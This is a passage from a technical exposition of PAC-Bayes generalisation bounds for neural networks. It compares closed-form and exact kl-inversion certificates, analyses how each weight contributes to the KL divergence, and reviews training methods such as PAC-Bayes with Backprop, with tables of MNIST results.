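This PAC-Bayes-λ bound holds for all λ at once, so we may choose λ after seeing the data. With λ = 1 it is 2(p + K), or 0.467 for the MNIST network. The best choice, λ ≈ 0.79, gives 0.447, the same as the quadratic bound. The two match because the refined inequality limits q − p to √(2qK), and Thiemann and colleagues replace this square root with λq/2 + K/λ, which is never smaller and equals it at the best λ. Introducing λ therefore makes the bound easier to minimise but not tighter.

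García-Pérez and colleagues gave two formulas in 2025. The first improves the refined Pinsker inequality by replacing K with K(1−p) in the quadratic bound. The second, p + K + √(2pK), improves a 2013 bound by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin by replacing its 2K term with K. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund had already proved the second formula in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023), apart from a small difference in the log term.

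The table compares the formulas for the MNIST network, for a network with few errors and a small divergence, and for one with no errors. The middle case is close to what Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues achieved on MNIST with data-learned priors.

| Bound | MNIST: p = 0.0951, K = 0.1385 | p = 0.02, K = 0.001 | p = 0, K = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kl inversion | 0.315 | 0.0269 | 0.0010 |
| Pinsker | 0.358 | 0.0424 | 0.0224 |
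| Quadratic, and PAC-Bayes-λ at the best λ | 0.447 | 0.0274 | 0.0020 |
| Quadratic with K(1−p) | 0.419 | 0.0273 | 0.0020 |
| p + K + √(2pK) | 0.396 | 0.0273 | 0.0010 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.534 | 0.0283 | 0.0020 |

Pinsker's bound is the best closed form in the first column and by far the worst in the other two. This is because the inequality behind it multiplies (q−p)² by 2, while the refined inequality behind the quadratic bound multiplies it by 1/(2q). The two factors are equal at q = 1/4. The refined inequality is closer to the true kl and gives the smaller bound when q is below 1/4, and Pinsker's does when q is above it.

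This condition depends on the value of q at the end of the calculation, which is the bound itself. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues and García-Pérez and colleagues both state it in terms of the true risk L(Q), which is misleading when applied to the finished bounds. The MNIST network's test error is 9.2%, so its true risk is almost certainly below a quarter, yet Pinsker's bound is smaller. For p = 0.0951, the bounds reach a quarter when K is 0.048. The MNIST network's K is almost three times that, so its bounds are above a quarter.

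The bound p + K + √(2pK) is tighter than Pinsker's for the MNIST network's p when K is below about 0.073, but it is never tighter when p is a quarter or more. García-Pérez and colleagues mapped which formula is tightest for each combination of p and K. Pinsker's is tightest over the largest area of the map, their second formula when both p and K are small, and their first when p is large.

Closed-form bounds on the kl inverse matter little for reporting a certificate, because bisection is exact and takes almost no time. Using one would add between 4 and 22 percentage points to the MNIST certificate.

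### Catoni's bound gives the same number

Catoni's 2007 bound, with its parameter λ, leads to another exact way to compute the certificate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derived a stronger version that holds for all λ > 0 at once, so we can choose λ after seeing the data. Writing a for λ/n, it is

L(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp(−ap − K) ) / ( 1 − exp(−a) ).

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) used this version of the bound to certify language models that judge whether other models' outputs are safe. They note that minimising it over λ gives the same value as inverting the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which they call the Seeger–Langford bound.

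The reason is that, for q at or above p, we can write the binary kl as a maximum:

kl(p||q) = max over a > 0 of [ −ap − log( 1 − q(1 − exp(−a)) ) ].

A maximum is at most K exactly when every term is at most K. Solving the inequality for a single a gives q ≤ (1 − exp(−ap − K)) / (1 − exp(−a)), which is the generalised Catoni bound for that a. The largest q that satisfies all these inequalities is the smallest of the bounds, which is also the larger root that bisection finds.

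For the MNIST network, the bound is 0.431 at a = 0.5, 0.330 at a = 1, and 0.324 at a = 2. The minimum is 0.3154 at a ≈ 1.48, which corresponds to λ ≈ 89,000.

Catoni's original bound has no log(2√n) term, and with a lucky choice of λ it would lower the MNIST certificate by about 0.0001. But fixing a = 1 in advance would raise the certificate by 0.014, so being able to choose λ afterwards lowers it far more than the log term raises it.

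Lamb and colleagues also use 2 + √(2n) instead of 2√n inside the logarithm, which is valid and slightly smaller for samples of 12 or more. This lowers K by about 0.000006 with 60,000 examples and 0.0004 with 792, the size of their smallest certification sample. The two methods give exactly the same result only if they use the same log term.

They also measured how much looser the closed-form bounds were than the exact value on their language models. On average, the Pinsker bound was about 0.015 above the exact value, and the PAC-Bayes-λ and quadratic bounds were both about 0.069 above it. These two have the same gap because they are the same bound when λ is optimal. Lamb and colleagues attribute the gaps to penalties that scale like the square root of KL/n, but this doesn't explain why the quadratic bound was looser than Pinsker's. A more likely reason is that many of the bounds were above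 0.25.

Minimising over λ has a small practical advantage over root-finding. Every λ gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early can only make the certificate larger than necessary. But Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues call finding the best λ "tedious", and bisection is simpler for a single certificate.

The Catoni form also leads to a closed form that works well on both sides of the crossover. Since 1 − exp(−x) is never more than x, we can replace the numerator with ap + K:

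L(Q) ≤ ( ap + K ) / ( 1 − exp(−a) ).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues prove this bound with a different parameter in place of a. The bound is a weighted sum of the sample error and the complexity term, and it also holds for all a > 0 at once. At the best a, it gives about 0.360 for the MNIST network and 0.0270 for the network with p = 0.02 and K = 0.001, compared with exact values of 0.315 and 0.0269.

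## What the KL divergence term measures and what makes it large

For Gaussian weights, KL(Q||Q0) is a sum of one term per weight, so we can see how much each weight contributes to the MNIST network's 8,300 nats.

### The charge for one weight

Suppose the prior gives a weight the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and training changes these to μ and σ. Write s = (μ − μ₀)/σ₀ for the shift, measured in prior standard deviations, and r = σ/σ₀ for the factor by which the noise has changed. The formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use then becomes

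KL = s²/2 + (r² − 1)/2 − log r.

The first term measures how far the weight has moved, and the other two measure how much its noise has changed. The weights are independent under both distributions, so the KL divergence for the whole network is the sum of the divergences for the individual weights.

| Change to one weight | Charge in nats |
|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 0.1 prior standard deviations | 0.005 |
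| Mean shifts by 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean shifts by 2 | 2 |
| Noise falls to 90% of its prior level | 0.010 |
| Noise falls to a half | 0.32 |
| Noise falls to a tenth | 1.81 |
| Noise falls to a hundredth | 4.11 |
| Noise doubles | 0.81 |

Doubling the shift in a weight's mean quadruples that shift's contribution to the KL divergence. Reducing the weight's noise increases the divergence much more slowly, since once the noise is small, each further halving of its standard deviation adds only about log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. A weight with a distribution that training leaves unchanged adds nothing, so a network can have any number of such weights without affecting its certificate.

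The 784-600-600-10 network has 836,400 weights and 1,210 biases, or about 838,000 parameters. Its KL divergence of 8,300 nats averages 0.0099 nats per parameter. If all of it came from shifts in the means, the typical parameter's mean would have moved by 0.14 prior standard deviations. If all of it came from reduced noise, the typical parameter's noise standard deviation would have fallen by about 10%. The same total could also come from 16,600 parameters whose means each moved by one prior standard deviation, while the other 98% did not change.

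A network with no training errors can have a KL divergence of up to 3,070 nats and still get a 5% certificate. This limit corresponds to a typical shift of 0.086. With a training error of 2%, the limit is only about 720 nats.

The centre of the prior matters because shifting the posterior mean away from it adds to the KL divergence in proportion to the squared distance. If Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had centred their data-free priors on zero instead of on the initial random weights, those weights alone would have added about 47,000 nats before any training, even with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the widest they tried.

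### Noise that the network can tolerate

Widening the prior reduces the KL divergence caused by shifting the posterior mean, but increases the divergence caused by making the posterior narrower than the prior. Widening the posterior to match avoids that increase, but a network with very noisy weights makes more errors.

Consider a weight that has to move a distance d and can tolerate noise of standard deviation σ. The cheapest prior width for this weight is √(d² + σ²), and the charge is then

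½ log(1 + d²/σ²).

The charge depends only on how far the weight has to move relative to the noise it can tolerate. A weight that moves 0.05 and tolerates noise of 0.05 costs 0.35 nats. If it tolerates only a tenth of that noise, it costs 2.3 nats. In practice all the weights share one prior width, so most of them pay more than this minimum. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried seven widths between 0.005 and 0.1. They found that larger values made training unstable and that smaller ones kept the posterior from exploring. (Picking the best of seven priors after seeing the results requires a correction of log 7, about 2 nats.)

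How much noise each weight should keep depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, noise of variance σ² in a weight with curvature h raises the expected loss by about hσ²/2. If training minimises the empirical risk plus KL/n, the best noise level satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σ₀² + nh.

If the loss has no curvature along a weight, that weight can keep all of its prior noise, which adds nothing to the KL divergence. With a prior standard deviation of σ₀ = 0.1 and n = 60,000 training examples, a weight with a curvature of 0.005 should have its noise standard deviation halved, which adds 0.32 nats. A small certificate therefore requires a flat minimum, where the loss changes little when the weights change.

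Both effects are visible in four networks that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained from data-free priors. The networks have the same architecture but different training objectives. The first three objectives come from the closed-form bounds, and the fourth adds a tenth of KL/n to the loss.

| Training objective | KL in nats | Error on the training images | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 4,860 | 15.3% | 0.330 |
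| Quadratic | 8,300 | 9.5% | 0.316 |
| PAC-Bayes-λ | 11,100 | 7.4% | 0.328 |
| Loss plus a tenth of KL/n | 41,100 | 2.4% | 0.552 |

Around the second network, reducing the training error by one percentage point offsets an increase of about 890 nats in the KL divergence. The third network's training error is 2.1 points lower than the second's, which offsets only about 1,900 nats, but its KL divergence is 2,800 nats larger. Its certificate is therefore worse even though it makes fewer errors. Removing the noise by fixing the second network's weights at their means lowers its test error from 9.2% to 5.6%.

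In 2001, John Langford and Rich Caruana adjusted the noise to the network's sensitivity. Many later theoretical bounds give every weight the same noise, which simplifies the algebra but lets the most sensitive weights limit the noise for all the others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, drop this restriction. They use a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly the outputs react to changes in the weights. They then solve for the noise that minimises the KL under the condition that, with probability at least one half, no output moves by more than a quarter of the margin, the lead that the correct label must have over the others.

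These bounds are at least as tight as earlier ones of the same type, but bounds of this type are still far too loose to be useful certificates. They add about 4√(KL/n) to the error, so with 60,000 examples they are vacuous when the KL exceeds roughly 3,750 nats. Their advantages are that they apply to the network with fixed weights and show how the architecture affects the KL.

### How rare good networks are under the prior

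The Gaussian formula gives the KL divergence for a particular posterior. The KL divergence of any posterior, Gaussian or not, also has a minimum that depends on how often the prior produces good networks.

Let G be the set of networks whose error on the certification sample is below some threshold, and let Q0(G) be the probability that a draw from the prior lands in G. Now reduce each network to a single bit that records whether it belongs to G. By the data processing inequality, this cannot increase the divergence, so

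KL(Q||Q0) ≥ kl( Q(G) || Q0(G) ) ≥ Q(G) log( 1/Q0(G) ) − log 2.

If the posterior draws only from G, the first inequality gives KL(Q||Q0) ≥ log(1/Q0(G)). The divergence reaches this minimum when Q is the prior restricted to G, as in the example of 100 networks out of 1,000, where the divergence was log 10.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the probability that the prior assigns to accurate networks. If every network drawn from the MNIST posterior has a training error below 10%, the prior must give such networks a probability of at least 10^−3,600. A posterior whose networks make no training errors can get a 5% certificate only if the prior gives such networks a probability of at least about 10^−1,330.

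These numbers are tiny, but random labels would make them far smaller. If the digits' labels are replaced with random ones, any network fixed in advance will get about 90% of them wrong, and the probability that it gets fewer than 10% wrong is below exp(−105,000). The same bound holds when this probability is averaged over the prior, so a posterior that fits random labels this well would almost certainly have a KL divergence of about 105,000 nats or more, compared with 8,300 for the real labels. Networks that memorise random labels can therefore have zero training error, but the divergence makes their PAC-Bayes bound useless.

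Architecture also affects how small the divergence can be. On the same digits, with the same training objective and a data-free prior, a four-layer convolutional network had a lower divergence (6,200 nats) and a lower training error (5.4%) than the fully connected network, and its certificate was 0.217. A likely reason is that random convolutional networks are closer to good digit classifiers than random fully connected ones are.

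### The best possible guarantee

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that the best guarantee any posterior can reach depends only on how the errors on the sample are distributed across networks drawn from the prior. The shape of the weight space, the number of weights and the process that generated the data affect the guarantee only through this distribution.

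The theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average sample error and a divergence like the KL, and that never decrease when either one increases. This includes the PAC-Bayes-kl bound but not bounds that also use the variance of the losses.

Suppose two networks have the same sample error, but the posterior increases the probability of one more than the other, relative to the prior. Evening out this difference leaves the average error unchanged and cannot raise the divergence, because the divergence is convex. The best posterior can therefore multiply the prior probabilities of all networks with the same error by the same factor. Finding it only requires choosing a factor for each level of error, which is a one-dimensional problem however many weights the networks have.

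They also show that moving prior probability to networks with lower errors can never make the best guarantee worse. However, the average error under the prior is a poor guide to how good that guarantee will be. In their example there are 500 data points and two networks, one that makes no errors and one that is wrong half the time. A prior that gives each a probability of one half has an average error of 0.25. A second prior puts all its probability on a single network with an error of 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is 0.015 for the first prior and 0.157 for the second. The first prior gives the lower bound despite its higher average error because a posterior that puts all its probability on the perfect network has a KL divergence of only log 2 from that prior.

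This helps explain a result that puzzled Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. They trained networks of 9, 13 and 15 layers, with about 6, 10 and 13 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The divergence per example was 0.0089, 0.0042 and 0.0053 respectively, so the smallest network had the largest divergence. They suggested that weights move less far in a larger space. Picard-Weibel and colleagues instead attribute the result to the priors, which were centred on weights already trained on other images. The larger networks were better after that training, so moving the posterior away from the prior could improve them less, and it stayed closer. This seems plausible, though the theorem is about the best of all posteriors, and a Gaussian one may be much worse.

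Picard-Weibel and colleagues use a 2004 bound by Catoni to calculate how much probability the prior must put on good networks. To guarantee a risk of G, the prior must give a probability of roughly exp(−2G²n)/δ to networks whose sample error is not much above G. For a 1.5% guarantee on 60,000 digits, they conclude that networks with errors below 1.65% must have a prior probability of at least 5 × 10⁻¹². They call this "far from negligible" and illustrate it with an imaginary prior that already sorts the digits perfectly into 20 clusters and only guesses each cluster's label. The probability that it guesses correctly is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, well below the required 5 × 10⁻¹².

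But the requirement comes mostly from the bound they chose. At its best setting, the 2004 bound has the Pinsker form, which is very loose when errors are rare. With the 20-cluster prior, it would give a guarantee of about 2.0%, while the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would give about 0.09%, because guessing 20 labels contributes only 45 nats to the KL divergence. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound could reach 1.5% even if error-free networks had a prior probability of 10^−390. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that a tighter bound would require less of the prior, but they don't calculate how much less.

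Their broader criticism does not depend on these figures. If the histogram alone determines the certificate, then a good certificate requires a prior that happens to suit the data, and PAC-Bayes does not explain why it does. They doubt that such natural priors exist for deep networks. For example, as very wide networks with Gaussian random weights get deeper, their outputs lose all connection to the input, so good networks become extremely rare. They see more promise in building knowledge about generalisation into the prior or the bound, as others have done by favouring networks that compress well.

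This seems right as a point about explanation, because a certificate can establish that a network's risk is low without showing why. But the histogram is still informative. Random weights lie within 8,300 nats of a decent digit classifier, while fitting random labels would take more than ten times as many. This is a fact about the architecture and the data, and it needs explaining.

### Paying for differences that do not matter

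The KL divergence compares distributions over weights, so changing the weights can increase it even when the network still computes the same function. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs through and replace negative ones with zero. If we multiply all of a ReLU's incoming weights and its bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same, but the divergence can change a great deal.

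Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, demonstrate this with a network with one hidden unit and two weights. Both weights have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 under the posterior, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the prior, so the divergence is 1 nat. Rescaling by a factor of 10 raises it to 99 nats, and larger factors increase it without limit.

The remedy is to rescale the posterior to minimize the KL divergence. The existing PAC-Bayes bound still applies, because it holds for all posteriors at once and the rescaled posterior makes exactly the same predictions. For a Gaussian prior centred on zero, Rouchouse and colleagues prove that there is a unique best set of scaling factors, which their algorithm finds by adjusting one unit at a time. When a unit has equal numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, the best factor makes the expected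 sum of squares the same for both groups.

The tests used fully connected MNIST networks with between 25,000 and 1.5 million parameters, and a CIFAR-10 network with 5.2 million. Rescaling typically reduced the divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which brought some vacuous bounds below 1. This halving is expected because the tests used a McAllester-type bound, which grows with the square root of the divergence.

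The gain would probably be smaller for networks like those of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. In the MNIST experiment, the prior standard deviation was 1 and the posterior's was 0.03, so each weight contributed 3 nats to the KL divergence through its reduced noise alone. For units with many more inputs than outputs, scaling up the incoming weights and their noise can remove much of this contribution. A narrower prior would also remove much of it, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already tuned the prior width and trained the noise.

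In principle, one could go further and compare only what the weights compute. Rouchouse and colleagues do this by replacing the weights with their signs and their products along each path through the network. These quantities don't change under rescaling, and by the data processing inequality the divergence between them is never larger than the one between the weights. Nobody knows how to calculate this divergence for a realistic network, because products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are not independent.

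Swapping hidden units within a layer also leaves the network's function unchanged. Two layers of 600 units can be arranged in (600!)² ways, and the natural logarithm of this number is about 6,500. A prior centred on zero makes all these arrangements equally likely, so concentrating the posterior on one of them can add up to 6,500 nats to the KL divergence without affecting the function. A prior centred on the initial random weights already favours one arrangement, which is another reason to use such a prior.

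### A simple task with an unbounded divergence

In 2020, Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that the divergence cannot always be kept small, even when a task is easy to learn and the prior and posterior are cleverly chosen.

The task is to learn a threshold on a line. The inputs are whole numbers, labelled −1 up to some unknown k and +1 above it. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any rule that picks a threshold consistent with them to get the risk below a quarter with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

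Livni and Moran show that for any learning algorithm, sample size and limit on the divergence, say a million nats, there is a hard distribution of inputs whose labels follow a threshold exactly. On that distribution, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either the divergence is above the limit or the risk is above a quarter. This is true for every prior, even one chosen by somebody who knows the distribution.

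The proof uses Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure. It gives a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order of the examples, not their values. Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from this set, with the threshold in the middle. To classify them accurately, the posterior must switch from −1 to +1 somewhere, and with m examples, its probability of predicting +1 must jump by at least about 1/m at one of them. The jump moves with that example, so there are as many different posteriors as there are places for the example, and no single prior can be close to most of them. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of places.

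The theorem depends on the distribution of inputs being chosen after the algorithm. If the algorithm had access to the distribution, it could pick from a list of roughly 1/ε thresholds, one of which is always within about ε of the truth. A uniform prior over that list would keep the divergence near log(1/ε).

The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) records an objection that the paper used a bound far from the tightest. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too, which makes sense because any bound that relies on the divergence becomes useless when the divergence is unlimited. The meta-review also records an objection that a one-dimensional task has little practical interest. Livni and Moran replied that the result extends to every class of predictors that contains thresholds, such as linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

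A stronger practical objection is that the theorem guarantees only very slow growth in the number of examples a useful PAC-Bayes bound needs as the range of inputs grows. The guaranteed growth is of the order of log*, the number of times one must take a logarithm before the result drops to 1 or below. With base 2, log* is at most 5 for every number up to 2^65,536. Inputs of 32 bits cause no difficulty, because a uniform prior over all 2³² thresholds gives a divergence of 22 nats, and 10,000 examples without errors then give a certificate of 0.3%.

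Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, address this by changing what the prior may depend on. They pair each training example with one from an imagined "ghost" sample of the same size. The prior may depend on all the pairs, but not on which member of each pair belongs to the training sample. Thresholds can divide 2n examples in only 2n + 1 ways, so with a uniform prior over these divisions, the KL divergence is at most log(2n + 1) nats. For 60,000 training examples, that is 11.7 nats, whatever the range of the inputs.

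More generally, they obtain a divergence of at most about d log(2n) for a suitable learning rule that minimises training error. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the predictors can label in every possible way (1 for thresholds). This bound recovers the classical guarantees that ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds do not, and it applies to predictors without any noise.

But it does not help with certificates for neural networks. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights, so for the MNIST network d log(2n) would be around ten million nats. The inequality that Grünwald and colleagues prove also differs from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. It uses an average over ghost samples instead of the ordinary divergence, so their priors cannot simply be inserted into the usual formula.

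## Training a network so that its certificate is small

Ordinary training produces a network that is hard to certify. Its weights are fixed numbers, so its KL divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite. Adding noise to the weights after training makes the divergence finite but rarely small. If each of the MNIST network's 838,000 parameters could tolerate noise with only a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, the reduced noise alone would add 1.5 million nats to the divergence. K would then be about 25, and the certificate would be 1 to many decimal places. The 0.3155 certificate used about 0.01 nats per parameter. Ordinary training does not keep the weights that close to the prior or make them that tolerant of noise.

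### Fitting noise to a finished network

Langford and Caruana (2001), in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds by adding noise after training, but only for networks with two hidden units. For each weight separately, they searched for the noise level that raised the training error by a fixed amount, either 1 or 5 percentage points. Adding noise to all the weights at once raised the error by more than that, so they reduced every noise level by the same factor until the total increase equalled the chosen amount. Their prior was a Gaussian centred on zero.

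They tried this on 100 examples of an artificial task in which only one of 25 inputs was informative, and on 200 examples from Adult, a standard census dataset. The bounds were below 1, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than a leading bound for networks with fixed weights. The noise also did less harm than expected on Adult, where it raised the error on new data by about half a percentage point, although the target on the training data was a full point.

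The method doesn't work for large networks. Dziugaite and Roy explain that a single weight in such a network often has almost no effect on the training error, so testing weights one by one reveals little about how much noise they can tolerate together.

### Gradient descent on the bound

Dziugaite and Roy instead adjusted all the means and noise levels together, by gradient descent on a PAC-Bayes bound. Their task was to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, with 55,000 training images. They first trained ordinary networks until these made almost no training errors. They then centred a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights and spent 200,000 steps minimising

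logistic loss + √(K/2),

where the logistic loss is a smooth upper bound on the 0-1 loss. The prior stayed centred on the random weights from which ordinary training had started. Finally, they computed the certificate by inverting the binary kl.

They used the Pinsker form for training because the exact inverse is almost flat when K is large. With a sample error of 0.1 and K = 20, an increase of 1 in K raises the exact bound by less than a billionth, so gradient descent gets almost no signal to reduce the divergence. The Pinsker bound is far above 1 at that point, but its slope is still about 0.08. (Dziugaite and Roy put the exact derivative at zero. It is never quite zero, because the inverse always stays below 1, as *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) points out.)

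| Hidden layers | Parameters | KL in nats | Test error of the stochastic network | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 3.5% | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 3.4% | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 3.3% | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 0.201 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | vacuous |

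The exact inversion in the final step made the bound much tighter. For the first network, it gave 0.161, whereas the Pinsker bound would have been 0.245. With random labels, √(K/2) alone was 1.35, and adding the training error of 11% brings the Pinsker bound to about 1.46. Exact inversion would give about 0.99, which is below 1 but much worse than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing.

With the true labels, the optimisation stayed close to the network that ordinary training had found. In each of the six experiments, the original weights were nearer to the centre of the final posterior than any of 10,000 random draws from it. So the optimisation mostly determined how much noise those weights could tolerate. With random labels, the weights moved a long way.

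### PAC-Bayes with Backprop

Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019), in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, proposed two new training objectives based on tighter bounds, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues developed the method into the one that produced the MNIST certificates. (The 2019 preprint reports a bound of 2.3% on MNIST with a data-free prior. Nothing close to this reappears in the later paper, whose data-free figures are the ones to use.)

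The method skips the ordinary training stage. The posterior starts equal to the prior, with a divergence of zero, and moves away only as far as doing so lowers the objective. K therefore starts near zero, which avoids the flat region of the kl inverse.

```
μ, ρ = μ0, ρ0                      # start at the prior
repeat for 100 epochs, for each minibatch:
    V = standard normal noise, one value per weight
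    σ = log(1 + exp(ρ))            # keeps σ positive
    W = μ + σ · V
    L = bounded cross-entropy of network W on the minibatch
    K = (KL(Q||Q0) + log(2√n/δ)) / n
    take a gradient step on f(L, K) with respect to μ and ρ
```

Here n is the size of the certification sample, not of the minibatch.

The line W = μ + σ · V lets ordinary backpropagation train a distribution. Once V is drawn, W gives the weights of an ordinary network, and backpropagation computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to each weight. The pathwise gradient is then g with respect to μ and g · V with respect to σ. For a weight with loss hw²/2, for example, g · V is h(μ + σV)V, which averages to hσ over many draws, so training reduces the noise on weights with high curvature h. A step takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

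One draw per step gives an unbiased gradient when the objective is linear in L. The objective f_quad below is not linear in L, so its gradient is slightly biased. This bias can affect the network that training finds, but it does not affect the certificate's validity.

The bounded cross-entropy loss raises every predicted probability below 0.00001 to that value and divides the resulting cross-entropy by log(100,000) ≈ 11.5. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 0.2, although guessing at random has an error rate of 0.9. Errors therefore count for much less in the training objective than in a certificate for the 0-1 loss.

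**The objectives.** These are the Pinsker, quadratic and PAC-Bayes-λ bounds, with the bounded cross-entropy as the sample error:

f_classic = L + √(K/2)

f_quad = L + K + √(2LK + K²)

f_lambda = L / (1 − λ/2) + K / ( λ(1 − λ/2) )

For f_lambda, training alternates between updating the posterior and updating λ, which starts at 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared these bound-based objectives with f_bbb = L + η · KL/n, the objective of Bayes by Backprop, a 2015 method by Charles Blundell and colleagues. f_bbb has a similar form but doesn't come from a risk bound, and its coefficient η must be tuned.

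### Which choices cost something

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried different prior widths, learning rates and momentum values, and kept the run with the lowest 0-1 certificate. Whether such a search needs a correction depends on which of these settings it varies.

The theorem requires a single prior, fixed in advance. To choose among C priors after seeing the data, we can apply the theorem to their mixture, which picks one of the C priors at random and draws the weights from it. The mixture gives any set of networks at least 1/C of the probability that the chosen prior gives it. Therefore

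KL(Q||mixture) ≤ KL(Q||chosen prior) + log C,

and K rises by at most log(C)/n. This is the union bound over priors, in a form that Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*, use.

The correction for choosing among priors is tiny. With seven prior widths and 60,000 examples, it raises K by 0.00003. Reeb and colleagues let training choose each prior setting freely and then rounded its logarithm to one of 1,201 values, which makes the correction 7.1 nats per setting. Dziugaite and Roy allowed an infinite list of prior variances and gave the j-th one a share of δ proportional to 1/j². At their starting variance, the correction is about 12 nats. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations would add only about 0.0006 to K with 30,000 examples, and they leave the correction out.

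Other choices count besides the prior's width. If we try ten random seeds for the prior's centre and keep the best certificate, we have chosen among ten priors. The same goes for trying several architectures, or both Gaussian and Laplace distributions. For a certificate on the bounded cross-entropy, the choice of probability floor also counts, because changing the floor changes the loss.

The learning rate, momentum, number of epochs, training objective and η affect only the posterior, so we can tune them to minimize the certificate without needing a correction or a validation set.

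The Monte Carlo step is an exception, because its guarantee applies to one posterior at a time. If we estimate the empirical risk of 100 posteriors and report the lowest certificate, we are more likely to report one whose risk estimate is too low by chance. The simplest remedy is to choose the posterior first and then draw fresh weights from it for the final certificate.

### Results on MNIST with data-free priors

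The table gives the 0-1 certificate and the stochastic network's test error for the fully connected network and for the four-layer convolutional one.

| Objective | Fully connected: certificate | Test error | Convolutional: certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_quad | 0.3155 | 9.21% | 0.2165 | 5.13% |
| f_lambda | 0.3275 | 7.32% | 0.2202 | 3.97% |
| f_classic | 0.3304 | 14.11% | 0.2277 | 8.69% |
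| f_bbb, η = 0.1 | 0.5516 | 2.93% | 0.3645 | 1.54% |

f_quad gave the lowest certificate for both architectures, but the three bound-based objectives are within about 0.015 of each other. Changing the architecture lowered the certificate by around 0.1. At its best λ, f_lambda is identical to f_quad, so the difference between those two rows must come from how training adjusted λ or from the settings that the search selected.

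Training for a small certificate made the networks much less accurate. Ordinary training of the same architectures gave test errors of 1.5% and 0.9%. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the noise in the weights, and fixing the weights of the f_quad convolutional network at their means halves its test error to 2.6%. The rest comes from penalising distance from a prior that was not trained on any data.

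Laplace distributions did no better than Gaussian ones. With f_quad, the convolutional network's certificate was 0.2425.

### Giving the KL term less weight

The KL term tends to dominate these objectives, so practitioners often multiply it by a small coefficient during training. The certificate still uses the full KL term, so it remains valid.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this with the convolutional network, using a coefficient they give as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another. With f_quad, the stochastic test error fell from 5.1% to 3.1%, but the divergence doubled and the certificate rose from 0.2165 to 0.2824. With f_bbb, the test error fell to 1.1% and the certificate rose to 0.497.

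The f_bbb rows in the table above show the same trade-off. The search tried five values of η from 0.00001 to 0.1 and chose the largest each time, because smaller values made the certificate worse. A small weight on the KL term therefore suits someone who mainly wants an accurate network, but not someone who needs a low certificate. We can't tell from either result which weight gives the lowest certificate.

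### Differentiating through the inversion

The closed-form objectives are all approximations of the number we actually want to reduce, the exact kl inverse. García-Pérez and colleagues train on that number directly. The inverse has no formula, but its gradient does. Write p for the sample error and q for the bound, so that kl(p||q) = K. Differentiating both sides with respect to the posterior's parameters gives

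( log(p/q) − log((1−p)/(1−q)) ) ∇p + ( (1−p)/(1−q) − p/q ) ∇q = ∇K,

and solving for ∇q gives

∇q = ξ · [ ( log((1−p)/(1−q)) − log(p/q) ) ∇p + ∇K ], with ξ = 1 / ( (1−p)/(1−q) − p/q ).

At each step, we find q by bisection and insert it into the formula. The extra computation is negligible.

The gradient was known before 2025. García-Pérez and colleagues credit a 2009 paper by Pascal Germain and colleagues with a special case and suggest that later work overlooked the technique. But Reeb and colleagues trained Gaussian processes on the exact inverse in 2018, often getting bounds less than half as large as those from other training methods. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) gives the same derivatives. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* also gives a formula, but its derivative with respect to p has the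 wrong sign, because the bound must rise when the sample error rises.

### Training on one loss and certifying another

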